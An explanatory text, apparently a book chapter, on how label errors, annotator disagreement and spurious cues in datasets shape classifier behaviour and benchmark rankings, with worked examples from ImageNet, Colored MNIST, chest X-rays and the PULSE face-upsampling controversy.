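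The correlation alone doesn't prove that the workers misjudged the tweets, because the way the tweets were selected could also have tied dialect to offensiveness. The smaller collection came from a search for terms in a database of hate speech. To test the labelling itself, Sap and colleagues asked new workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. With no further information, 42.5% of the answers about tweets in African American English were "yes". This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race.

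Of the workers, 75% described themselves as white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment can't show which answers were right, but it is good evidence that the instructions affect the labels.

### Wrong labels in test sets

Some labels are simply mistakes. In a test set, they cause a model to lose points for correct answers. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such mistakes in ten widely used datasets. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a classifier to pick out suspects. For each example $x$ with recorded label $y$, they took the probabilities from a model that had not trained on that example and calculated the margin

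$$p(y \mid x) - \max_{j \neq y} p(j \mid x).$$

A strongly negative margin means the model gives a different label a much higher probability. Northcutt and colleagues used the same probabilities to estimate how many labels were wrong in total, then flagged that many examples, starting with the lowest margins. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was reviewed. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

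The average error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%. In ImageNet's validation set, the workers rejected 2,916 of the 5,440 flagged labels, which is 5.8% of the set's 50,000 labels. MNIST had the lowest error rate, 0.15%. The method flagged 100 of MNIST's 10,000 test labels, and the workers rejected 15 of them.

Even 15 wrong labels now matter for MNIST. The best methods are right on about 99.87% of the 10,000 test digits, which leaves 13 errors. To make only 13 errors, a classifier must return the recorded label on at least two of the 15 images where the workers did not support it. The workers also judged something slightly different from what NIST recorded. NIST's label is the digit the writer was told to write, while the workers judged what the image looked like. If someone told to write a four produced what everyone reads as a nine, the label is correct about the writer's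 intention but wrong about the mark on the paper.

These counts are minimums, because the method only checks the labels it flags. When experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet images that it had not flagged, they found fault with 16% of the labels, and Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true error rate was closer to 20%. That is well above the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found, but much of the gap comes from how the two groups define an error. In more than half of the faults among the unflagged images, a second label was also valid, and Volkov and colleagues count the original label as correct in such cases.

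The method does worst when annotators consistently make the same mistake, because a classifier trained on their labels learns the mistake and doesn't flag it. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. The method estimated that 2% to 6% of the test labels in this collection of scanned documents were wrong, while human reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the pages. The review took seven people about two years.

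Wrong labels also build up in tests meant to be difficult, because developers often make such tests by keeping only the images that existing models get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, applied this filter to ImageNet and found that 61% of the images missed by all 66 classifiers had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Guo's figures imply that about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images were missed by every classifier, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Human checks can help. For ImageNet-A, a test made with a similar filter, annotators then picked out clear pictures of single objects, and Guo estimates that about 10% of its labels are wrong.

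### How wrong labels can reorder scores

Suppose a test has 10,000 images and 3% of its labels are wrong. A model that recognises every object correctly will score 97%. For any other model, let $a$ be its accuracy on the correctly labelled images and $m$ the share of the wrongly labelled ones on which it returns the recorded, wrong answer. Its score is then

$$0.97\,a + 0.03\,m.$$

The table compares two imaginary models. Model A recognises objects better. Model B has learned more of the annotators' mistakes, which is possible if the training labels contain those mistakes.

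| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 9,700 correctly labelled images | 98% | 97% |
| Recorded wrong answers on the other 300 | 10% | 60% |
| Right answers on the other 300 | 85% | 35% |
| Published score | 95.4% | 95.9% |
| Accuracy after correcting the labels | 97.6% | 95.1% |

Model B scores half a point higher than Model A on the published labels, but two and a half points lower once someone corrects them. B has the higher published score whenever $0.03\,(m_B - m_A)$ is greater than $0.97\,(a_A - a_B)$. Only mistakes with a pattern can strongly favour one model. If the mistakes were random, neither model could predict them, so $m$ would be low and similar for both, and the ranking would usually stay the same.

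Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on the 1,428 ImageNet images for which workers had agreed on a better label. NASNet, a large model, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. Some reversal is inevitable, since no answer can match both labels. But to rank higher on the original labels, larger models must have given those incorrect labels more often, which suggests that they had learned the annotators' habits.

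Correcting the labels left the ranking of the 34 models on the whole validation set largely unchanged. The relabelled images were too few to matter, and most models differed in accuracy by more than the errors could hide. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if the share of relabelled images rose from about 3% to 9%.

### Answer keys for language models

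Many tests for language models are exams, and the answer key supplies the labels. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate by Gema and colleagues that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contain errors. Accounting for these errors can change the ranking of models in the worst-affected subjects. The report also describes an audit of fourteen Arabic tests that removed up to 3.1% of the questions from each. Translated tests are especially prone to wrong labels, because a translation can change which answer is right.

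Makers of new tests often reuse questions from old ones, including their mistakes. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used a statistical method from educational testing to look for bad questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% had answers that were wrong or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest.

Some audits leave the final judgement to another model. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot replies. It flagged 450 of 8,552 test pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the human choice to be wrong in 191 of them. This is weaker evidence than a rejection by human reviewers, because the judge models differed in strictness and the label was meant to record a human preference.

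Such errors matter more when the competing systems have similar scores. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) notes that the leading systems for deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence score within a point of each other, so a few per cent of wrong answers can decide their ranking. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a similar finding for tests in which models turn questions into database queries.

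### When annotators disagree

Developers often ask several people about each example and record only the majority answer. If five workers each make a mistake 20% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong in only about 6% of cases. But voting cannot remove a mistake that the workers share, and it hides real differences of opinion. If 60% of all workers would find a tweet offensive and 40% would not, a panel of five will label it offensive 68% of the time, and a very large panel will almost always do so.

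Sap and colleagues measured how far their workers agreed. Two workers gave the same answer 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone, and 74% of the time on whether it offended them personally. Some of this agreement is luck. The usual correction is the kappa statistic,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.48 for the first question and 0.30 for the second. The lower value means that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement, so 74% is not much of an improvement.

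Whether to treat disagreement as noise depends on whether the question has an answer independent of what the annotators think. A question about a snake's species has one. Volkov and colleagues found a picture labelled as a Saharan horned viper, traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and concluded that it shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same. More votes from people who don't know snakes would not have settled this. Disagreement is still a useful sign that someone should check the label. The experts who reviewed ImageNet for Northcutt and colleagues disagreed at first on 23% of the images, but agreed on an answer for each after discussing them.

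No expert can settle whether a tweet is offensive, so the developer wants to know how people rate it, and it makes sense to keep all the ratings. CIFAR-10H, a relabelled version of the CIFAR-10 image test set, keeps about 50 votes per image. A classifier trained on votes could learn to give a tweet a 60% chance of being found offensive, much as the digit classifier gave the ambiguous mark a 60% chance of being a seven. Someone would then have to decide openly what to do with a tweet that offends 60% of people.

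The votes still depend on who casts them. Suppose 60% of white workers and 20% of Black workers find a tweet offensive. In a pool that is three quarters white and one quarter Black, 50% of workers will label it offensive, but in an evenly split pool only 40% will. A developer who doesn't record who cast each vote cannot tell which kind of pool produced the result.

Sometimes people disagree because the question is flawed. ImageNet has separate classes for laptop and notebook computers, which even experts cannot tell apart. Volkov and colleagues accept either answer. Land found exam questions that also had no single defensible answer.

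## How training turns patterns in the data into rules

Collecting and labelling examples leaves many patterns in a dataset, and a classifier does not rely on all of them. Whether training turns a pattern into a rule depends mostly on how well the pattern predicts the labels and how easy it is to learn. Researchers can study both influences by adding a cue of known strength to simple images, often MNIST digits.

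### A colour that predicts the label

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Colored MNIST, in which a model must classify digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They reversed a random quarter of the correct labels, so even a model that recognised every digit would match only 75% of them. They then coloured each digit red or green. In the training set, red usually goes with the label "high" and green with "low". This pairing holds for 80% of the images in one part of the training set and 90% in the other. It holds for only 10% of the test images, so most red digits there are labelled "low".

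If the two training parts are the same size, colour matches the label in 85% of all training images. The table shows how often each cue would match the label in 10,000 images.

| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both match the label | 6,375 | 750 |
| Only colour matches | 2,125 | 250 |
| Only shape matches | 1,125 | 6,750 |
| Neither matches | 375 | 2,250 |
| Total right when following colour | 8,500 (85%) | 1,000 (10%) |
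| Total right when following shape | 7,500 (75%) | 7,500 (75%) |

A model could also combine the two cues. When they agree, which happens on 6,750 training images, they are right 94% of the time, so the model should give the answer they share. When they disagree, colour is right on 2,125 of 3,250 images, or 65%, so the model should follow colour. The best answer therefore matches the colour in every case. In terms of log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of "high" divided by the probability of "low"), the best prediction is

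$$\pm \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} \pm \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} = \pm 1.10 \pm 1.73,$$

where the first sign comes from the shape and the second from the colour. The colour term is larger, so it always decides the answer. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, derive the same predictor and point out that it is wrong on 90% of the test cases.

Arjovsky and colleagues' trained network came close to this. It was right on 87.4% of the training images and 17.1% of the test images, far below chance. It probably exceeded 85% in training because it also memorised some individual images. The test figure is what we would expect if the network followed shape on about one in nine of the images where the cues conflict. A second network, given the same digits in grey, scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test.

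The first network failed even though its training worked as intended. Colour was the better predictor of the training labels, and a rule that ignored it would have had a higher average loss. Using ten times as many images from the same two sources would multiply every count in the training column by ten, so the best rule would stay the same.

The training data contained a sign that colour was unreliable, because its accuracy varied from 80% in one part to 90% in the other, while the accuracy of shape was 75% in both. Training that minimises average loss on the pooled images cannot use this difference, but invariant risk minimisation, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, is designed to. They note that the makers of MNIST discarded similar information when they mixed the two groups of writers.

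### Simple cues that beat reliable ones

In Colored MNIST, the shortcut is the more reliable cue in training, but networks sometimes adopt a shortcut even when it is less reliable. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with artificial data in which each example is a list of 50 numbers. A single cut-off on the first number separates the two classes, except for the 10% of examples in a middle zone, where the number doesn't predict the label. A model that uses only this number can therefore be right at most 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 numbers predicts the label perfectly, but the classes alternate along it in seven bands, so a model needs six cut-offs to use it.

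Networks trained without the first number learned the banded ones and classified every test example correctly. When Shah and colleagues put the first number back, accuracy fell to about 95%. They then shuffled the numbers among the examples to find out which ones the networks used. Shuffling the first number reduced accuracy to 50%, while shuffling the other 49 had no effect. Trying different learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not help.

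Shah and colleagues got a similar result with pictures. They joined a digit to each photograph, placing a zero above every car and a one above every truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify by the digit alone, and swapping the photographs between classes made no difference. One of the networks could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when given only the photographs. The digits were somewhat more reliable, so the artificial data is better evidence that simplicity itself matters.

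Earlier research had mostly credited this simplicity bias with helping networks to generalise, because simple rules tend to work on new data from the same source. Shah and colleagues suspected that it also explains many shortcuts, if the misleading cues in real data are usually the simple ones. A green background, for instance, is easier to detect than the shape of a cow. But their measure of simplicity, the number of cut-offs, works only for artificial data, because nobody can count the cut-offs needed to recognise a cow.

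### The cost of a complicated rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure simplicity in bits, which works for any cue. Imagine sending the labels of $N$ images to someone who already has the images. One could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever extra information the receiver needs to correct its predictions. The expected length of the whole message is

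$$J(p, N) = L(p) + N \cdot E[-\log_2 p(y \mid x)],$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule $p$ and the last factor is the average number of extra bits per label. A label costs nothing if the rule was certain of it and right, and one bit if the rule gave it a probability of 50%. The theory is that a trained network behaves like the rule with the shortest total message.

To estimate $L(p)$ for a cue, Marty and colleagues train networks on larger and larger samples in which only that cue is informative. They add up the extra bits the networks need on new examples before their predictions stop improving. A rule is simple in this sense if a network learns it from few examples.

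In one experiment, colour matches the label 75% of the time and shape always does. Under the colour rule, each label costs

$$-0.75 \log_2 0.75 - 0.25 \log_2 0.25 = 0.81 \text{ bits},$$

and under the shape rule it costs nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that the colour rule takes 20 bits to describe and the shape rule 2,000. The totals are equal when $20 + 0.81N = 2{,}000$, which gives $N \approx 2{,}440$. With fewer images the colour rule is cheaper, and with more the shape rule is. If colour matched 90% of the labels, each would cost only 0.47 bits under the colour rule, and the crossover would move to about 4,220 images.

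The theory therefore predicts that more data can remove a simple shortcut. More data cannot do this in the original Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels contradict the shape, so encoding a label takes 0.81 bits using shape but only 0.61 using colour. With enough data, a rule that uses both cues needs the fewest bits, at 0.51 a label, but its answers still always match the colour.

The theory also predicts that still more data can lead a network to learn a complex shortcut. Marty and colleagues built a set of images in which shape matches the label 85% of the time. Red indicates the label "high" in half of the images and "low" in the other half, so colour alone doesn't predict the label. But a column of pixels at the edge of each image shows one of 100 patterns, 50 for each half. A network that memorises all the patterns can use them to identify which half an image belongs to, and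 then predict every label from colour.

If that rule takes 10,000 bits and the shape rule 2,000, memorising the patterns takes fewer bits in total above $8{,}000/0.61$, or about 13,100 images. A network trained on 10,000 images would then rely on the digits' shapes and keep working if someone replaced the patterns, while one trained on 50,000 would rely on the patterns and fail. These bit counts are again only illustrative, but Marty and colleagues observed the same sequence in trained networks, whose reliance on shape rose with the amount of data and later fell.

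Across many settings of cue reliability and number of patterns, the predicted crossover points correlated at 0.976 with the dataset sizes at which networks changed their main cue. This is impressive, although the predictions came from training similar networks on one cue at a time. The experiments establish that the speed at which networks learn single cues predicts which cue they will choose, but they don't establish that networks choose the shortest message. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, and they shifted gradually from one cue to the other, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

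The formula may also explain why Shah and colleagues' networks never switched to the banded numbers. The simple cue was uninformative for only 10% of the examples, so relying on it added 0.1 bits per label. If the rules again differed by 1,980 bits, the crossover would come at 19,800 examples instead of 2,440, so the networks may have had too little data. Alternatively, training may have failed to reach a better rule that was available.

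### The shortcut's head start

Gradient training adjusts a network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A cue that reduces the loss early can therefore influence the network's predictions before the network has learned anything more complicated. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this happens in one simple case.

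Each input in their model is a list of $d$ numbers, all either 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as XOR. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a small share $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label on its own, so putting weight on either barely reduces an untrained network's loss, while putting weight on the third number reduces it at once.

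The proof divides training into two main phases. In the first, the weights for XOR and for the shortcut both grow exponentially, but the shortcut weights get a much larger initial push and soon dominate. In the second, the network uses the shortcut to classify most examples correctly and confidently. These examples then have little loss left to reduce, so they barely change the weights, and the XOR weights almost stop growing. By the end, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut holds and 0% on the exceptions. This happens with about as much data as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

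The theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer, trained on fresh examples at every step, as $d$ becomes very large. It also requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as $d$ grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and an idealised calculation for one neuron. In the calculation, the XOR weight grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

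which is 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are. Having a tenth as many exceptions thus makes the network learn the intended rule about four times more slowly. In the simulations, networks with enough exceptions did eventually learn XOR, but some of their neurons still responded to the shortcut. This differs from the idealised compression account, in which a network drops a shortcut completely once a better rule becomes cheaper.

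A cue's influence also depends on how many examples share it, according to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026), which analyses linear networks trained on clustered data. Suppose two clusters follow a shortcut and each hold 47.5% of the examples, while two others contain the exceptions and each hold 2.5%. If the cluster centres lie one unit from the origin, at right angles to one another, and the examples around them have a variance of 1, the weight on a cluster with share $\pi$ is $\pi/(1+\pi)$ after training. This is 0.32 for each large cluster and 0.024 for each small one, a ratio of 13 to 1. If the examples within each cluster were identical, all four weights would be equal. Real examples do vary, which helps explain why the few crossed sevens in a training set can have so little effect on a network.

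### Copying a skew or exaggerating it

A model that has learned a skew may reproduce it in the same proportion or make it larger. In the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, 85% of the red digits have the label "high". For a red digit, the best predictor gives "high" a probability of 94% when the shape also suggests "high" and 65% when it doesn't. Across all red digits these probabilities average 85%, the same proportion as in the data. But most software returns only the most likely answer, which is "high" for every red digit, so the proportion labeled "high" rises from 85% to 100%.

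The table compares this case with two others. The middle row uses a second example from Kamath and colleagues, in which shape matches 90% of the labels and colour 77.5% on average.

| Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | Red digits labelled "high" | Average probability of "high" for red digits | Red digits the model calls "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 100% |
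| 90% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 72% |
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The best predictor exaggerates the skew only in the first row, where shape is the weaker cue. In the second row, its answers always follow shape. Because shape is sometimes wrong for reasons unrelated to colour, the link between colour and answer is slightly weaker than in the data. When shape is always right, the answers have exactly the same skew as the data. Exaggeration is therefore most likely when the evidence for the intended rule is weak, as in a blurred photograph or a very short text, and the software must give a single answer.

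A developer could avoid the exaggeration in the first row by having the software pick its answers at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The share of red digits called "high" would return to 85%, but overall accuracy on new images from the training sources would fall from 85% to 78%. Showing users the probabilities does not reduce accuracy, but a user who always acts on the most likely answer will exaggerate the skew just as the software did.

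These figures describe the best possible predictor, and a trained model can do worse. Shah and colleagues' networks could have reproduced the relation between the first number and the label exactly by using the other 49 numbers, which were perfectly reliable. They used only the first number and so exaggerated that relation. They remained confident even when all the other numbers indicated the opposite answer.

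### The dispute over data and models

In June 2020, a picture of Barack Obama set off a public argument about whether bias comes from the data. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that turns a pixelated image into a sharp photograph of a face. Given a pixelated picture of Obama, it produced the face of a white man. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* reports that it also gave the actor Samuel L. Jackson blonde hair and showed Muhammad Ali as a white man.

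Brad Wyble, a professor at Penn State University, tweeted that the image showed the dangers of bias in AI (Synced, 2020). Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." LeCun wrote in the same tweet that PULSE made everyone look white because its network had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African (reproduced in The Gradient).

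This is a good argument about causes because only the data changes and the program stays the same. In Colored MNIST, also, if the colours had matched the training labels only half the time, they would not have helped reduce the average loss, and the classifier would have learned the shapes. PULSE's developers also blamed the imbalance in the faces used for training. According to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, after they trained the program on a more diverse set, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%, so it still did not work equally well for everyone.

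Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written *Gender Shades*, replied that talking only about data played down systemic bias among the people who build these systems. *Representing the Underrepresented* sides with Gebru and describes biased data as a product of wider social disparities. On this view, correcting a mostly white collection of faces once is not enough. People chose to collect it, train on it and release the result, and they will make similar choices with the next dataset if nothing else changes. *How "Unbiased" AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes* adds that even a system built on unbiased data, such as one that advises lenders, can have biased effects.

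Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, disputes a different part of LeCun's position, the idea that a model merely reflects its dataset. Hooker argues that algorithms are not impartial and that some designs do less harm than others, so changing the design can be easier than collecting comprehensive data. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises Hooker's argument that, to repair the data, developers must know in advance which attributes lead to harm and have complete and reliable labels for them. Even then, the model may learn the same information from other features.

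The experiments on digits support Hooker's main claim. Arjovsky and colleagues trained two networks on the same digits and labels. The one that received colour as input scored 17.1% on the test, while the one that didn't scored 73.0%. Returning the most likely answer instead of a probability is also a design choice, and it can turn an 85% skew into a 100% skew.

PULSE had to make a choice of this kind because many different faces shrink to the same few pixels, and the program returned just one. The artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces from the same picture of Obama and the same underlying network by starting the search from different random points. A skew in the training faces could therefore have affected the output less if the program had searched differently or shown several results.

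Design has limits too. The grey images helped only because somebody already knew that colour was irrelevant. Removing the colour spares a developer from labelling it on every image, which is Hooker's second condition for repairing data, but the first condition, knowing which feature is the problem, still applies. A developer who has never noticed that contradictions often contain the word "sleeping" has no reason to design a model that ignores it. And if colour and shape both match every training label, as the scanner's grey line and the stroke of the seven do, a different design might make the network rely on shape, but the developer can't tell from the data which of the two is the shortcut.

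LeCun was therefore right about where PULSE's skew came from, but a model can increase or reduce the skew in its data. Gebru's point concerns who decides what to collect, test and release, which this kind of calculation can't settle. The products tested in *Gender Shades* are better evidence for her point, because they improved after outsiders published their error rates.

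## Testing a dataset and a model for unwanted cues

Some tests for misleading cues need only the dataset, so a developer can run them before building the real model. Others need a trained model, and often data from another place or a record of which group each example belongs to.

### Hiding the part that should matter

A developer can test a dataset for unwanted cues by removing the part of every input that holds the answer, training a new classifier on what remains, and comparing its accuracy with guessing. If the classifier does better than guessing, it must be using something else in the input. The classifiers that labelled sentence pairs without the premise are an example of this test on text. With images, the developer crops or blacks out the relevant area of every picture.

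Dhar and Shamir (2021) tested Yale Faces B, a collection of portraits taken in a controlled setting, by keeping only a 20-by-20-pixel square of background from the corner of each photograph. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) reports that a network trained on these squares identified the person about 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% for guessing. The squares look blank to a human eye, but if all the pictures of one person are taken in one sitting, small peculiarities of the lighting or the camera can be enough to tell people apart.

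The effect is weaker in pictures from many photographers. A network given similar squares from COIL-20, a set of 20 objects photographed on a turntable, was right 27.8% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. On ten classes of web photographs from ImageNet, it was right about 17% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

This test needs an area that clearly should not matter, and many images have none. Erukude and colleagues suggest instead putting whole images through a wavelet transform, which separates coarse from fine detail, and training again. Accuracy fell from 59% to 50% on the ImageNet classes but stayed at 100% on COIL-20 and rose from 70% to 80% on a smaller set of Yale faces. They take a steady or rising score as a sign of hidden cues. The evidence for this is weak, because the smaller Yale set has 165 images and they tested on 15% of them, so a rise of ten points is two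 or three pictures.

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) hid the lungs in 93,203 chest X-rays and trained models to detect five conditions. Even with a rectangle over both lungs, the pneumonia model gave a patient who had the disease a higher score than one who did not at least 74% of the time. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray did so 60% of the time. An enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs can show outside the masked area, which makes some of the results for other conditions less suspicious. Pneumonia is an infection inside the lungs, so its result is harder to explain this way.

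Training on masked images shows that the dataset contains a cue. To find out whether an existing model relies on it, Sourget and colleagues also gave masked images to models trained on whole ones. For every condition, these models did better on X-rays with the lungs blacked out than on X-rays showing only the lungs. A model that has never seen a blacked-out image may react to the mask itself, which makes the comparison imperfect, but the result still suggests that the models did not rely mainly on the lungs.

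The test cannot detect a cue inside the relevant area. Sourget and colleagues ran the same experiment on photographs of the back of the eye, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc. The results looked good, with a score of 0.78 when only the disc was visible and 0.58 or less without it (0.5 is guessing). They then slightly enlarged the visible area for only one of the two classes, and the model separated the classes perfectly. It was sensitive to the size of the disc, which on its own is not a sign of glaucoma.

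The opposite error is to find a cue in the data and assume that the model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched the MultiNLI sentence pairs for patterns of wording that predict the label. They had a language model rewrite sentences to remove each pattern without changing the correct label, then measured whether the classifier became less confident in the label associated with that pattern. The classifier built on the language model BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, and one built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, relied on six. In a similar search of sentiment data, they found patterns but no sign that the model used any of them, and correcting for them did not help.

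### Guessing which dataset an image came from

If several datasets were all fair samples of the same visual world, no classifier could tell which of them a new image came from better than by guessing. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested this by taking 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known datasets and using the name of the dataset as the label. Their best classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. When they cropped images from five datasets to show only a car, accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars themselves differed between datasets, with one dataset favouring side views and another racing cars.

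Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with three much larger web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. They trained a network on a million images from each. It correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They also tried all 20 combinations of three datasets from a list of six, and accuracy never fell below 62%. As a control, they split a single dataset at random into several "datasets". A network could then learn the labels only by memorising individual images, which quickly became impossible as the number of images grew.

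The differences that the network found in the main experiment were therefore real, but they were not necessarily in what the pictures show. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) points out that the three collections contain images of different sizes, and that developers usually resize them all to 224 by 224 pixels before training. Shrinking a large photograph leaves different traces from enlarging a small one. To test whether networks rely on these traces, Saleknia and Sabokrou made images of meaningless texture. Three networks trained to name the dataset assigned 75% to 83% of the images made at 100 by 100 pixels to DataComp, where small images are common, and about half of those made at 640 by 640 to CC.

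They then shrank each image, enlarged it again and subtracted the original, which isolated what resizing removes. Networks trained on these differences alone did even better than networks trained on the images. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) had taken the opposite approach, discarding the pixels and keeping the content. The table combines the results.

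| What the method had to work with | Right dataset named | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 84.7% | Liu and He |
| Differences left by resizing | 88–89% | Saleknia and Sabokrou |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% | Zeng and colleagues |
| A paragraph describing the image | 66.1% | Zeng and colleagues |
| A one-sentence caption | 63.8% | Zeng and colleagues |
| One average colour per image | 48.5% | Zeng and colleagues |
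| Groups of similar content, formed without the dataset names | 47.0% | Saleknia and Sabokrou |

Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude from the last row that the datasets differ little in content. They used a network called DINOv2 to describe each image, sorted the descriptions into three groups, and checked how well the groups matched the three datasets. This is a demanding test for differences in content, because sorting finds the most obvious divisions, such as people versus landscapes, and can miss that one dataset has somewhat more of many different things. Their evidence from resizing is also less clear-cut than it looks, because the detail lost in shrinking an image includes the edges of objects.

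The captions are the best evidence that content matters. A program wrote them, and image quality may have affected its wording slightly, but a sentence such as "a bridge over a river" contains no traces of resizing. The 64% accuracy from captions alone means that the datasets differ in what they show. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and DataComp more digital graphics. The texture experiment shows just as firmly that resolution also reveals an image's source, so the 84.7% doesn't measure differences in content.

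A dataset-naming test can only compare datasets with one another, so it would not reveal that two collections both leave out rural homes. A high score also does not mean that either dataset is unfit for a particular task. If each label is equally common in both datasets, knowing which dataset an example came from does not help a classifier predict its label.

### Trying the model somewhere else

When labels are more common in one source than another, a model can raise its score by recognising the source. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, with 400 cases of pneumonia at A and 50 at B. A model that recognises only the hospital, perhaps from a marker that technicians place in the frame, gives all of A's patients the same high score and all of B's the same low one. It ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, counting ties as half, with a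 probability of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{400}{450} - \frac{600}{1550}\right) = 0.75.$$

The figure within either hospital is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A developer can therefore detect this shortcut by scoring each hospital separately, or by testing the model at a hospital that supplied none of the training data.

*A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* describes two cases in which outside tests found weaknesses of this kind. Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that the quality of pneumonia detection varied substantially between hospital systems. DeGrave and colleagues found in 2021 that models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays could use confounding features of the images instead of signs of disease.

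A change in accuracy at a new site is ambiguous because the new cases may be harder or easier. Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to find pictures of people in the PASCAL dataset and measured average precision, which reaches 100% when the classifier ranks every picture with a person above every picture without one. It scored 20.7% on PASCAL and 48.3% on another dataset, Caltech-101, but a classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 99.6% there. Caltech-101 was an easy test, and the PASCAL classifier achieved less than half the score that was possible on it. Interpreting the change therefore requires a comparison with a model trained at the new site, as in NIST's 1992 experiment with two groups of writers.

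Some shortcuts also work on data collected elsewhere. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) lists documented cases from medical imaging, including a model that detects a collapsed lung by the chest drain. Doctors insert the drain to treat the condition, so the model recognises patients who have already been diagnosed. Hospitals everywhere use chest drains, so the model could also score very well at a second hospital. It would still fail on the untreated patients who need it most, and developers have to test the model on these patients separately to see this.

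Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used a different check, which a developer can run on the original dataset. They tested whether networks could predict something that the images should not show. Using knee X-rays from a large osteoarthritis study, they trained networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that the networks did so with moderate accuracy. According to Healthcare in Europe, the networks probably picked up differences in the clinics' equipment and markers, and removing such cues helped little. The networks could also learn the year an X-ray was taken.

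Age, sex and weight affect both knees and diet, so a knee image may contain a little information about diet. A score slightly above guessing therefore doesn't prove that the network used a hospital cue. The experiment is more useful as a warning about other results from the same images. If a network can predict beer drinking moderately well from a knee image, moderate accuracy at predicting a disease is weak evidence that the network has found signs of the disease.

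Researchers can now also alter a medical image and see how a model's predictions change. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a program that adds signs of one disease to a normal chest X-ray. When its developers gave the altered images to existing models, the predicted probabilities of other diseases rose as well. The models may have learned which diseases tend to occur together, or they may respond to any abnormality. Or the program may add more than its developers intended, so a doctor would need to check the images.

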